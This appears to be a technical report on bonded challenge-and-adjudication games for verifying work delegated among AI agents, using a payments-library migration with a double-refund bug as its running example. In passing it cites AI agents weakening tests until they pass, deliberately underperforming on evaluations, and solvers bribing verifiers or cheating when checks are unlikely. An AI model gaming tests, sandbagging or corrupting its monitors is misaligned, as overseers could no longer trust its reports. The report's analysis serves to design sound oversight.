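# Recursive challenge-and-adjudication games for checking the work of AI sub-agents

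## Delegated work and why it is hard to check

A recursive challenge-and-adjudication game is a procedure for deciding whether to accept work that someone else has done. The worker submits a result along with a deposit. The result stands unless somebody disputes it, usually by putting down their own deposit. A third party then rules on the dispute. The game is recursive because that ruling can be disputed in the same way, and whoever made it loses a deposit if a later ruling goes the other way. The hope is that participants who could lose money by being wrong will mostly take care to be right, so that the person who needs the work can accept most of it unread.

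Computer scientists developed the main ideas for checking delegated work by studying cases where a weak computer relies on a stronger one, and blockchain developers later added financial stakes. More recently, interest has turned to AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks and often pass parts of those tasks to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat this kind of delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. Delegation also brings what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which whoever does the work may have different aims from whoever ordered it and may not reveal how the work went.

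### The payments library

Suppose a company's software uses an old payments library to charge cards and issue refunds, and the company asks an AI agent, A, to switch the software to a new library. A hands the migration to agent B. B rewrites the code and asks agent C to write and run the tests. B later reports that the migration is complete and that every test passes. A, B and C form a delegation chain, a series of agents in which each passes part of its task to the next.

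Suppose also that the new code contains one mistake. When a refund request times out, the code sends it again, and the customer gets the money twice. C overlooked timeouts when testing, so B's report is accurate but doesn't mention the mistake.

A could check B's migration by redoing it and comparing the two versions, but then A would not have needed to delegate it. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), writing about outsourced computing in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, point out that a group can easily agree on an answer if every member works it out alone, but that the computation is often too heavy for this in practice. Software is also harder to compare, because two correct migrations can differ on nearly every line, so a mismatch would not show that B's version was wrong.

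A has reasons not to simply trust B's report. Jain and colleagues ask what would stop a dishonest server from returning a random answer to save effort when the customer cannot tell the difference. Tomašev and colleagues cite work showing that language models are prone to overconfidence when they are wrong, and that systems trained on an imperfect measure of success can learn to score well on the measure while missing its purpose. An agent that weakens a test until the test passes would be an example. They also cite controlled experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. But the double refund could happen without any of these problems, even if B is sincere.

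B's report is even less reliable in a chain, because B is passing on what C reported. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed statement about it, while A monitors how well B monitors C. Under their proposal, B is responsible to A for the whole delivery, including C's part, and can seek compensation from C. A then knows whom to blame, but a signature only establishes who made a statement. The refund bug would remain even if B signed a statement that all tests passed.

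The other obvious remedy is a vote, in which A asks, say, three agents whether B's code is sound and goes with the majority. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) observes that buyers in crowdsourcing markets often check one worker's answer against another's in a similar way. However, a majority is reliable only when fewer than half of the voters are wrong, a limit that *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) takes as its starting point. There is no particular reason to expect this condition to hold with AI agents. If three agents each overlook the timeout one time in five, and their oversights are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three run on the same underlying model and overlook the same things, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, which is no better than a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues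 use the phrase "cognitive monoculture" for the large-scale version of this problem, in which a whole economy of agents depends on a handful of models and fails all at once.

### Four ways to verify a finished task

Tomašev and colleagues sort verification methods into direct inspection, audit by a trusted third party, cryptographic proof and game-theoretic consensus. The methods A can use depend on the task.

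In direct inspection, the delegator itself evaluates the outcome. A must have the ability, tools and permission to do so, the outcome must be observable and not too complicated, and success must not be a matter of taste. Their standard example is code that comes with test cases, and the migration fits it only in part. A can rerun C's tests with little effort, but will learn only that the code passes the tests C happened to write.

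If the delegator lacks the expertise or access to check the work, and no tool can check it, a trusted third party can, such as a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel. A might well need one if the refund code handles card data that A has no right to see. But A must then have grounds for trusting the auditor. Human auditors are also scarce, and the strain of following long records of an agent's reasoning makes them worse at finding errors.

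A cryptographic proof can show that a specific program ran correctly on a given input and produced a given output, without revealing the data. It suits open settings where the parties have no reason to trust each other, provided that someone can define "correct" as the execution of a program. Producing such proofs takes extra time and computing. C could use one to prove that the test suite ran and that B's code passed, but the proof would not show whether the suite should have included a timeout.

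Game-theoretic consensus applies when several agents can examine the same outcome and some mechanism can reward them according to what they report. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the reward goes to those who gave the majority answer. This is meant to make the truth a Schelling point, an answer that agents who cannot confer choose because each expects the others to choose it. The researchers suggest that this approach could make language models more robust as judges of complex tasks, and they name TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation on the Ethereum blockchain, as an inspiration.

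The comparison with TrueBit is a little misleading, because TrueBit doesn't count votes. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a system in which a single objection opens a dispute and a fixed procedure decides whether the objection was right. The difference matters a good deal for AI agents. Under a majority rule, three copies of a model that all miss the timeout collect a reward for agreeing, while the one agent that noticed it gets nothing. A challenge rule pays that agent if it can demonstrate the double refund.

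Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to settle disputes that is much closer to a challenge game. It is meant especially for subjective and hard-to-verify work. The agent doing the task deposits money before starting. The task counts as a success unless the delegator objects within a set period and matches the deposit. If no algorithm can resolve the objection, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

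They also want delegators to plan for verification in advance, by splitting any task that is too hard to verify into smaller ones until somebody can check each piece. This is sound advice for the migration. A could separate the refund code and demand a precise specification for it, though someone would still have to remember that requests time out.

### Roles, deposits and some game theory

Papers on these games use overlapping names for the participants. This report uses the names in the table, which also adds a fourth agent, D, with an interest in B's code.

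| Role | What the participant does | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Hands out a task and relies on the result | A (and B, in dealing with C) |
| Solver | Does the task and submits a result | B (and C, for the tests) |
| Checker | Examines a result and may go on to challenge it | D, reading B's code |
| Challenger | Formally disputes a result or a ruling | D, after filing a claim that refunds go out twice |
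| Verifier | Rules on a dispute and can lose money for a wrong ruling | An agent or panel that weighs D's claim against B's reply |
| Referee | Decides the last, smallest point of a dispute; trusted, but with little computing power | A simple program that runs one disputed step and compares the output |
| Final authority | Gives a ruling that nobody can challenge | The company's head of payments, say |

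The literature uses "verifier" for two different roles. Teutsch and Reitwießner use it for anyone who checks a solution for errors, a role the table calls "checker". Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, use it for the agent that rules on a dispute, and the table follows them. Complexity theorists also mean the one who decides, but they assume their verifier is honest and has nothing at stake, which makes it closer to a referee. The "verifier's dilemma" concerns checkers. If cheating is never worthwhile, checking isn't either, so checking stops and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Teutsch and Reitwießner's "Judges" are referees in the table's sense, while their "Referees" mostly make sure that the other participants submit the right data on time.

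A bond is a sum that a participant deposits and forfeits if found to be wrong. Slashing means taking away all or part of it. On a blockchain, bonds can be collected and slashed by a smart contract, a program that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. The challenge window is the period in which others may dispute a result or ruling before it becomes final. If D files its claim a day after the window closes, B keeps its bond and the bug remains in the company's software. Escalation means taking a challenged ruling to a new verifier or a higher authority.

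Whether D looks for an error depends on the expected value of looking, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose B's bond is $500, D would receive all of it for a successful challenge, and D puts the chance of an error at 10%. Suppose also that D is sure to find any error there is, and that finding and demonstrating it costs $20 (the falsification cost). The expected value of looking is then 0.1 × $500 − $20 = $30, so D should look. If D puts the chance at 2%, the expected value is −$10, and D is better off not looking.

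A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by departing alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching sides alone, and the same is true of everyone driving on the left. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and some may be bad. For example, a market in which all checkers approve everything without reading it, and are paid for approving, could be stable. A Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out gains from departing together. B and a verifier could agree in private to share the proceeds of a false ruling, even if neither could gain without the other.

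### From refereed games to AI agents

The idea of learning the truth from opponents comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. Feige and colleagues explained their 1988 model with a courtroom. Two lawyers know every detail of a case, and one wants the judge to get the facts right while the other wants to mislead. The judge has little time and cannot tell which lawyer is which. Feige and colleagues proved that a judge limited to a modest number of steps can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) recounts that Feige and Kilian later extended this result to every problem solvable in exponential time by allowing many rounds of private questioning. Theorists call these contests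 refereed games, and the results assume that the contestants have unlimited computing power.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) adapted the scheme to ordinary computers. A client sends the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a prototype for Windows programs and experiments on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that one protocol from this line of work is now in commercial use among competing, self-interested parties. Migrating a library is outside the scope of such protocols, which the paper describes as designed for fully specified computations that give the same output every time.

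The assumption that one server is honest is also a strong one when the servers are strangers. Jain and colleagues added deposits, which a cheater forfeits to the parties it has harmed, but they still relied on someone checking diligently. Teutsch and Reitwießner, who credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with the core of their dispute procedure, thought this was unrealistic too. They wrote that in a large public network, a person who checks loyally for no reward most likely does not exist. Their system, TrueBit, therefore pays its checkers and plants deliberate errors for them to find.

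Shi and Joo's Operator protocol, dated July 2025, extends the idea to open-ended work by AI agents. One proposed use closely resembles the payments migration. A maintainer of open-source software publishes a desired change and a test suite, a solver submits code with a bond attached, and anyone may then look for an input that makes the new code fail. The earlier designs all rely on a judge, a client or Ethereum's network of miners to make a correct final decision. It is hard to say who could do this for open-ended work, so Shi and Joo put the verifier's own money at risk and let others challenge the ruling. They argue from incentives and offer no trial of the protocol. Their argument assumes that for any incorrect result, at least one participant can detect the error and demonstrate it at finite cost, so they advise using the protocol only for tasks where falsification is practical. The double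 refund would meet that condition, since a single simulated timeout exposes it. It is much harder to say whether a migration that works but leaves messy code for the next engineer would meet it.

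## The game from task to final ruling

Shi and Joo posted their protocol on 1 July 2025 as *Horus* and later retitled it *Operator*, so both titles refer to the same protocol. A game begins when someone publishes a task and ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for long enough.

### From the task to the first ruling

Shi and Joo write a task as T = (C, I, D), where C is a set of constraints on how to do and verify the work, I is the intent, or what the solver should achieve, and D is the data to work on. (C and D here are unrelated to agents C and D in the payments example.) For the migration, the intent might be that charges and refunds work as before through the new library, and the data would be the company's existing code. The constraints might specify which files the solver may change, how long the challenge window lasts and what a challenger has to demonstrate. Verifiers will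 later judge the work against the task's wording, so if A asks only for code that passes all the tests, B can argue that the double refund breaks no rule.

A publishes the migration as an open call instead of handing it straight to B. Agents apply with a proposed strategy and a bond, and the network (the blockchain or similar system that keeps the records and holds the money) chooses one. It can take the first agent to post a large enough bond, or draw at random from a pool of qualified agents. Neither rule compares the proposed strategies, so A could end up with the quickest applicant rather than the most careful, and would be relying on the bond to deter careless ones.

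The solver's result, R = (O, E), consists of an output O and evidence E that the output is correct. B's output is the new code, and its evidence might be C's test results. The challenge window opens once the network publishes both. Any agent can challenge the result by posting a bond and presenting a falsification (a demonstration that the result is wrong). Shi and Joo require this bond when they set out the steps, but later describe it as optional. If no valid challenge arrives in time, the result becomes final and the solver gets its bond back. Shi and Joo don't explain who decides whether a challenge is valid.

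In their open-source example, the maintainer merges the new code only after the window closes. A would be wise to wait too, since a duplicate payment is hard to recover. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) instead lets the agent keep working during the window and delays only the settlement of damage claims. This design suits losses that money can compensate for.

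A challenge creates a dispute Q = (T, R, A), made up of the task, the result and the challenger's argument. The network chooses a verifier or a panel to rule on it, using a commit-reveal pattern. Each panel member first publishes a scrambled version of its decision, which it can't change afterwards, and unscrambles it once all the others have published theirs. This prevents panel members from copying each other, although they can still make the same mistake independently. The ruling must favour either the solver or the challenger, so there is no verdict for a migration that is sound apart from one function. A new window then opens for challenging the ruling.

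### Two rounds over the double refund

Suppose B's bond is $500, as before, while challengers post $100 and verifiers post $300. D simulates a timeout and files a log showing the same refund going out twice. The first verifier rules for B, reasoning that the card processor's servers discard repeated requests. In fact, they discard a repeat only if it has the same reference number as the original, and B's code creates a new number each time. Another agent, G, spots this and challenges the ruling. The network chooses a second verifier, which rules for G, and nobody challenges that ruling.

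| Step | Bonds the network holds | What follows if nobody challenges in time |
|---|---|---|
| B submits the code | B $500 | B recovers its bond and the bug goes live |
| D challenges the result | B $500, D $100 | (A verifier has to rule first) |
| The first verifier rules for B | B $500, D $100, first verifier $300 | B and the first verifier recover their bonds, D loses $100 and the bug goes live |
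| G challenges the ruling | B $500, D $100, first verifier $300, G $100 | (A new verifier has to rule first) |
| The second verifier rules for G | B $500, D $100, first verifier $300, G $100, second verifier $300 | B and the first verifier lose their bonds, D receives $600, G receives $400 and the second verifier recovers $300 |

Shi and Joo award the solver's bond to a successful challenger, but they don't specify who receives the bond of a verifier who ruled wrongly. The last row assumes that D counts as the challenger who defeated B, and that G collects the first verifier's bond. The table also assumes that the network holds every bond until the last window closes. If B could withdraw its $500 after the first ruling, nothing would be left for D when G won.

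It is also unclear whether D could appeal the first ruling without waiting for someone like G. D loses $100 if the ruling stands, so D has a strong reason to fight it, but Shi and Joo write that "a new challenger" disputes the ruling.

After D and G win, A still has no working migration. The ruling rejects B's code but doesn't repair it, so presumably A has to publish the task again.

### What makes a ruling final

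The process continues until a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full challenge window. Shi and Joo set no maximum number of rounds, and nobody in the basic game acts as final authority. A ruling may go unchallenged because it is right, but also because G was busy elsewhere, or saw the mistake and didn't have $100. In the example, the wrong ruling for B would have become final if nobody had challenged it, just as the correct ruling for G did.

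Shi and Joo write that the protocol guarantees the eventual correction of any falsifiable error. This is hard to reconcile with their stopping rule, which gives D no way to reopen a case once the window has closed. The guarantee can therefore cover only errors that someone challenges in time. They suggest paying some agents to look for errors, which would make the absence of a challenge more reassuring but would not remove the deadline.

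When local verifiers can't settle a dispute, Shi and Joo suggest escalating it to a more secure system. They compare this with optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum but rely on it for settlement. The comparison works well for exact calculations, where Ethereum can check a disputed step. For the refund code, the higher authority might have to be the company's head of payments. The game would then have a final authority after all, and the hardest cases would depend on that person's judgement.

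### Judging rulings and checking subcontracted work

The game and delegation are both recursive, but in different ways. In Shi and Joo's game, a new verifier judges an earlier verifier's ruling. Both consider the same question about the same code, such as whether refunds go out twice, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. In a delegation chain, the checks cover different pieces of work. A checks B's code and also whether B properly checked C's tests, and the checking ends with an agent that delegated none of its part. A system can have one kind of recursion without the other. For example, a company could allow five rounds of appeal over B's code without ever asking who wrote the tests.

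For delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues have A rely on B's signed reports about C, because A often can't inspect C's work directly. A has no contract with C, and B may not want A to know who its supplier is. The paper's example report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time C used. A report only helps if B is good at checking, so the paper suggests that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. But B could follow a certified procedure, give C's tests 0.87 and still miss the timeout, and A couldn't tell from the score what was missing.

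Signatures are more useful afterwards, for working out what happened. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes them as evidence of exactly what an agent sent and of who delegated to whom, but not of whether the output was harmless. The delegation record can still be false if only one side signs it, because someone who stole C's signing key could claim that B had given C a job. Of the three record formats the paper compares, only the one that also requires the delegator's signature prevents this.

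*RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between AI agents, also requires both signatures. It gives each sub-delegation its own record of what the agent agreed to do. After the double refund, A could use this record to see whether B had asked C to test timeouts. If B hadn't, C may have done everything it promised.

Secure hardware doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some processors can attest which program they are running, so A could verify B's attestation while B verified C's. Whether A can then trust C depends on what the attestations cover and what authority B has to vouch for others. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware for AI agents, treats attestation across several agents as a basic open problem. Tomašev and colleagues also don't quantify how much assurance remains after each link. Their framework is conceptual and has no formal bounds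 or theorems, as *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out.

B answers to A for C's part as well as its own, but Tomašev and colleagues fear that in a long chain nobody will be answerable. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade. If B accepted full liability for the migration, A would be protected only up to the amount B could pay.

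Running a separate challenge game on each link also creates a timing problem. Suppose C delivers its tests on Monday and B delivers the code on Wednesday, each with a three-day challenge window. If D demonstrates the bug on Friday, B could lose its bond, but C already got its bond back on Thursday. B would have to pursue C under their contract, or settle for damaging C's reputation. B could avoid this by setting the window for C's tests to close after the window for B's code.

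### Other designs for disputes

Other designs make different choices about who can challenge, who rules and when the process stops. The procedure from Tomašev and colleagues uses deposits and expert panels. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for prediction markets where traders can submit evidence as well as place bets. GenLayer's *appeal process* is part of a blockchain whose validators use AI models to decide open-ended questions.

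| Design | Who may challenge | Who rules | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Joo | Any agent that posts a bond | A verifier or panel, with a new one for each challenge | A window closes without a challenge |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The delegator, with a bond that matches the solver's | An algorithm or, if that fails, a panel of human experts or AI agents | The window closes or the panel rules |
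| Hossain and colleagues | Any market participant who wins an auction for the right to dispute | The language model that made the original decision | The window closes or the model decides again |
| GenLayer | Participants who post a bond | The original validators and new ones, with the number doubling each round | A majority agrees or every validator has taken part |

Under Tomašev and colleagues' rules, D could only tell A about the double refund and hope that A filed a challenge. D would have no right to a reward, so it would have less reason to look for bugs. But their design handles late discoveries better than Shi and Joo's. An error found after the window closes still lowers the solver's reputation score, which gives a solver that wants future work a reason to fix the error.

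In *Evidence Markets*, traders might bet on which of several language models is best at a task. They can submit test questions with answers, and the models' results on those questions determine the probability that the market settles on each model as the winner. Another language model acts as judge. It provisionally decides whether to admit each question and gives its reasons. It should reject questions that are irrelevant, wrong or duplicates.

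Traders have a limited time to bid for the right to dispute a decision. The right is sold in a second-price auction, so the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner stakes money and submits a written counter-argument, and the same judge decides again with the full history available. If the judge reverses its decision, the trader gets the stake back and a small reward from transaction fees. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake.

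The judge in this design has no money at risk. The second decision helps only if the model can recognise its mistake once somebody explains it. That seems plausible for a point like G's about reference numbers, which is easy to overlook but easy to confirm. It is less plausible when the model lacks the knowledge to follow the objection.

Hossain and colleagues argue that only traders who know of an error have a reason to dispute, since others would expect to gain nothing. But in a market that settles on the submitted evidence, a trader with a large bet could profit from a wrong reversal. A trader who liked the original decision could also win the auction and argue badly on purpose, though this would cost them their stake. Hossain and colleagues propose limits on stakes to stop wealthy participants from dominating disputes. They acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure and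 that the design needs substantial work before it is ready for a real-money market.

GenLayer's process is closer to Shi and Joo's, but new validators join the original ones instead of replacing them. The new validators first decide whether the case should be evaluated again. If so, a new leader evaluates it and the combined group reviews the outcome. The group doubles each time, so the process must stop when it runs out of validators. Keeping the original validators preserves their knowledge of the case, but may make an early mistake harder to overturn than it would be with an entirely new panel.

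### Suitable tasks and evidence from practice

One use that Shi and Joo propose for their protocol barely meets their condition that tasks be "tractably falsifiable", even though they present the protocol as a way to verify arbitrary tasks. In this use, an agent asks for a set of software tools, and a challenger can object that the solver's list leaves out a good option or doesn't suit the task. The challenger can easily show that a tool is outdated, but whether a missing tool belonged on the list is often a matter of opinion.

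They also want each deployment to publish a "governance envelope", a set of public rules about which tasks its verifiers can handle, how diverse those verifiers must be and how to interpret unclear instructions. The rules might specify whether the spirit of a task outweighs its letter. Such a rule could decide the case if A had asked only for code that passes the tests. Some disputes will therefore depend on how well the rules are written, however careful the solver and verifiers are.

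The other main requirement is that verifiers be independent enough not to share assumptions that hide errors. Shi and Joo's rule of thumb is that more bonded verifiers probably make a deployment safer, but this is true only if the additional verifiers differ in some relevant way. If every verifier believes that the card processor discards repeated requests, G will lose no matter how many verifiers the network can choose from. Shi and Joo call for minimum standards of diversity but don't propose a way to measure it.

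The protocol appears to have no published test or live deployment. Y Combinator's listing for *Operator.io*, the company Shi and Joo founded, advertises a service for deploying AI agents and assigning them tasks. They published the protocol under the name Operator Labs, whose blog has promoted other projects, including a shared ledger of AI agents' memories.

A simpler scheme, described in the 2026 paper *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, has been implemented. A user who believes that an agent has broken a promise posts a bond and files a claim. The agent's provider sends the session record to a verifier, which checks that nobody has altered it and decides whether the agent broke the promise. If it did, the user gets the bond back and receives a sum set aside for the purpose. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond. The implementation relies on a trusted independent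 verifier, which Shi and Joo hoped to avoid.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined how well language models rule on disputes from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses a bonded challenge system called UMA. Models with controlled access to public information closely matched UMA's final outcomes. This suggests that they could give sensible first rulings on factual questions, although UMA's outcomes aren't necessarily correct. It doesn't show whether a second AI verifier would have caught the first one's mistake about the refunds.

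## Bonds and penalties for solvers, challengers and verifiers

In the dispute over the double refund, B posted $500, each challenger $100 and each verifier $300. These amounts were arbitrary. Shi and Joo propose a rule for choosing them, which they call the falsification condition:

B > F/P_e

Here B is the bond at risk, F is the falsification cost and P_e is the estimated probability that an error exists. The paper applies the rule to solvers, challengers and verifiers, and argues that when it holds, honesty is the only rational choice for all of them. The rule correctly identifies when looking for errors is profitable, but whether it is profitable to cheat or to judge a dispute carelessly depends on other quantities.

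### When it pays to look for errors

The condition restates the earlier calculation of whether D should look for an error. D's expected profit from looking is P_e × B_S − F, where B_S is B's bond, so looking is profitable when B_S > F/P_e. If F is $5, the bond must exceed $250 when P_e is 2% and $5,000 when P_e is 0.1%. If the bond makes errors rarer, it therefore has to grow to keep checking profitable, which is the source of the verifier's dilemma.

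A large bond costs an honest solver little, because the solver normally gets the money back. At 5% annual interest, locking up $5,000 for three days costs about $2. Mistaken rulings can cost much more. If verifiers wrongly ruled against one honest solver in a hundred, each solver would expect to lose $50 and would raise its price to cover the loss. A correct result is risk-free only if verifiers never make this mistake, though Shi and Joo write that it carries no risk.

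### When it pays to cheat

B doesn't care whether D makes a profit, except that it affects B's chance of getting away with cheating. B cares about the gain from cheating, G (a sum of money here, not the agent G). Suppose checkers catch cheating with probability d, and B then loses both the gain and the bond. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − d)G − d × B_S, so deterrence requires

B_S > G(1 − d)/d

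A bond of $300 satisfies the falsification condition when F is $5 and P_e is 2%. But if B could gain $1,000 by cheating and had a 50% chance of not being caught, it would expect to make $350. D would expect to make $1 by checking, so cheating and checking would both be profitable. Deterring B would take a bond of more than $1,000, or more than $2,000 if B kept the gain even when caught, as it would if the gain were computing costs saved by skipping tests.

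The opposite problem can arise when the gain is small. If G were $100 and d were 90%, a bond of about $11 would be enough to deter cheating, but no checker would spend $5 for a 2% chance of winning $11. Checking would stop and d would fall to zero. The solver's bond must therefore be large enough both to attract checkers and to deter cheating.

Shi and Joo's argument that cheating is irrational omits G, the solver's gain from cheating. They calculate the solver's expected loss as P_e × B_S and observe that it exceeds F. With the $300 bond, B's expected loss would be $6, which is more than the $5 for F. But F is D's cost, and B would compare its $6 loss with its $1,000 gain.

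P_e also changes meaning. In the falsification condition it is the chance that a result is wrong, but in the solver's expected loss it is the chance that someone challenges a wrong result. If, for example, 2% of migrations contain a serious bug and checkers catch 90% of those bugs, putting 90% into the falsification condition would give a minimum bond of $5.56, far too little to attract a checker.

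The same ambiguity affects the forecast that the protocol will get stronger as language models improve, with F falling towards zero and P_e rising towards one. The forecast is plausible if P_e is the chance of catching an error. But better models should also make fewer errors, so P_e in its original sense, the error rate, should fall. If F fell from $5 to $1 while the error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the minimum bond would rise from $250 to $1,000.

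The chance of catching a cheat can also depend on how much it cheats. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to check the training of machine-learning models. Its scheme checks a random sample of training stages, aiming to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every deviation. If three stages were sampled out of many, a solver that faked half of all stages would have about an 88% chance of being caught, and one that faked 1% would have about a 3% chance. Faking more stages saves more money, so the frauds that save the most are also the most likely to be caught. Sampling works less well for software, because a single malicious line could be worth a great deal to B and would be easy to miss.

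Zhao and colleagues also warn that designs with infrequent checks need high stakes. By the formula above, a 1% chance of exposure would require a bond 99 times the gain.

### Frivolous and missing challenges

A challenger's bond, B_C, discourages baseless objections, which waste verifiers' time and delay good work. Shi and Joo note that it also adds (1 − P_e)B_C to the challenger's expected cost. If B_C is $50, F is $5 and P_e is 2%, the solver's bond must exceed (5 + 0.98 × 50)/0.02 = $2,700, more than ten times the $250 threshold without a challenger's bond.

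This overstates the problem for a competent checker, because the formula describes somebody who challenges every result, even without finding an error, and so forfeits $50 in 98% of cases. D would file a challenge only after finding an error, and would then lose the bond only if the verifier made a mistake. If verifiers wrongly reject 10% of valid challenges, the solver's bond needs to exceed only about $283.

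| Chance that the result is wrong | Minimum solver bond if challengers post nothing | If they post $50 and challenge every result | If they post $50 and challenge only after finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $250 | $2,700 | $283 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $54,950 | $5,561 |

(The last column assumes that checkers find every error and that verifiers wrongly reject 10% of valid challenges. The others assume that verifiers are always right.)

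The right size for a challenger's bond depends mainly on how accurate the verifiers are. Suppose solver B's code is correct and D challenges it anyway. If B posts $500, D posts $100, and the winner takes the loser's bond, D expects to profit when verifiers accept more than one baseless challenge in six. Raising B's bond makes baseless challenges more attractive because D stands to win more. Shi and Joo suggest calculating the challenger's bond from the solver's, which would help.

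If verifiers are wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a challenger's bond of more than $56 discourages baseless attacks on a $500 solver bond, while a challenger with genuine evidence still gains by filing at any bond below $4,500. If verifiers are wrong 40% of the time, the workable range shrinks to between $333 and $750. At 50% it disappears, because evidence no longer affects the ruling.

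In practice the upper limit is lower, since D may be short of cash or unsure of the evidence. Designers may also set these bonds too high, because they see the frivolous challenges but not the good ones that a checker decided not to file.

Shi and Joo would leave the amounts to the market, with the delegator or competing solvers setting the solver's bond. They expect this to satisfy the falsification condition but don't explain how. A is unlikely to know D's costs or how often B makes mistakes, and solvers will prefer small bonds unless a large one wins them more work.

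### Making careful rulings pay

For verifiers, Shi and Joo again require a bond larger than F/P_e. A bond of this size gives someone like G a reason to challenge a bad ruling, but the requirement doesn't account for the verifier's own costs. To judge D's claim properly, a verifier might have to run B's code and read the card processor's documentation. A short derivation, which is not from their paper, shows when a verifier would do this work.

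Suppose a careless verifier rules correctly with probability a0, while a careful one does so with probability a1 at an extra cost of c. Later verifiers overturn wrong rulings with probability r_w and correct rulings with probability r_c. A verifier that loses its whole bond, B_V, when overturned has these expected costs:

Careless: B_V × [(1 − a0)r_w + a0 × r_c]

Careful: B_V × [(1 − a1)r_w + a1 × r_c] + c

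Subtracting one from the other shows that care pays only if

(a1 − a0)(r_w − r_c)B_V > c

For example, suppose care raises a verifier's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 and costs $4, and later verifiers overturn 60% of wrong rulings and 10% of correct ones. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × B_V must exceed $4, so the bond B_V must exceed $40. These overturn rates would arise if challengers contested 80% of wrong rulings and 40% of correct ones, and the next verifier was right 75% of the time.

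The verifier also needs a fee high enough to make the work worthwhile. With a $40 bond, a careful verifier expects to lose $6 to slashing and spends $4 on careful checking, so the fee must be at least $10. With the $300 bond from the earlier example, the minimum fee rises to $49, of which $27 covers the expected slashing for correct rulings that later verifiers overturn. A delegator who raises the bond without raising the fee may drive careful verifiers away.

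The table keeps the same accuracies and the $4 cost, but changes how often later verifiers overturn correct rulings.

| Wrong rulings overturned | Correct rulings overturned | Bond must exceed | Minimum fee at that bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | $40 | $10 |
| 60% | 40% | $100 | $46 |
| 60% | 50% | $200 | $106 |
| 60% | 60% | No bond works | None |

If r_c equals r_w, a careful verifier is as likely to lose its bond as a careless one, so no bond makes care worthwhile. If r_c is higher than r_w, a larger bond discourages care even more. If most verifiers shared the first verifier's mistake about repeated refund requests, a verifier that investigated and ruled for D would probably lose its bond on appeal. Verifiers would then do best by predicting later verifiers' opinions, true or not.

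Even in the favourable case, $40 may not be enough. If careful verifiers are wrong 10% of the time and it costs G $5 to examine a ruling, G needs a prize of more than $50 to make examining rulings worthwhile. If G doesn't examine them, nobody overturns wrong rulings and the verifier's incentive disappears. G must also receive the money. Shi and Joo mention "burning" a growing share of the verifiers' stake in each round. If this means destroying it, as it usually does on blockchains, G's prize would have to come from somewhere else.

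### Who monitors the monitor

The overturning rates depend on later verifiers, whose care depends on the verifiers after them. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that this regress needn't be endless. Three guards could watch each other in a circle, or voters could remove a corrupt supervisor. Some officials are also honest by conviction and have the power to discipline others, and Hurwicz called them "intervenors". The final authority in a challenge game has to be something like an intervenor, because no later ruling can take its bond.

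Hurwicz also denied that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. The usual argument that they do compares only the moves that the rules allow, but real participants can break the rules. Shi and Joo conclude that correctness is a Nash equilibrium of their game, but this shows, at most, that nobody gains by submitting a wrong result or ruling within the protocol. B might still gain by bribing a verifier or by breaking into the system that holds the bonds.

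*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) proves a more pessimistic result about bribery. In its model, each monitor can investigate the previous one at a cost, but investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and a monitor can take a bribe to stay silent about what it finds. To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the culprit's fine. But a large reward tempts monitors to accuse without investigating, so the fine for a false accusation must be larger still. The next monitor's reward must then be at least as large as that fine, so rewards and fines grow along the chain.

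The amounts therefore grow with every level. If false accusers pay the fine at most 90% of the time, each reward must be at least 11% larger than the last. A reward of $300 would grow to about $860 after ten levels and $58,000 after fifty. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain, including the first, investigates truthfully. The proof works backwards through the chain, since a monitor has no reason to be honest if the next one won't investigate.

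Challenge games have some protection against bribery that this model lacks. Strulovici's chain has a single monitor at each level, whereas B would have to bribe every agent that might find the bug. But B and D would still do better together if B paid D to keep quiet. D's reward is only B's bond, so a successful challenge moves $500 from B to D, and B also loses its payment for the job.

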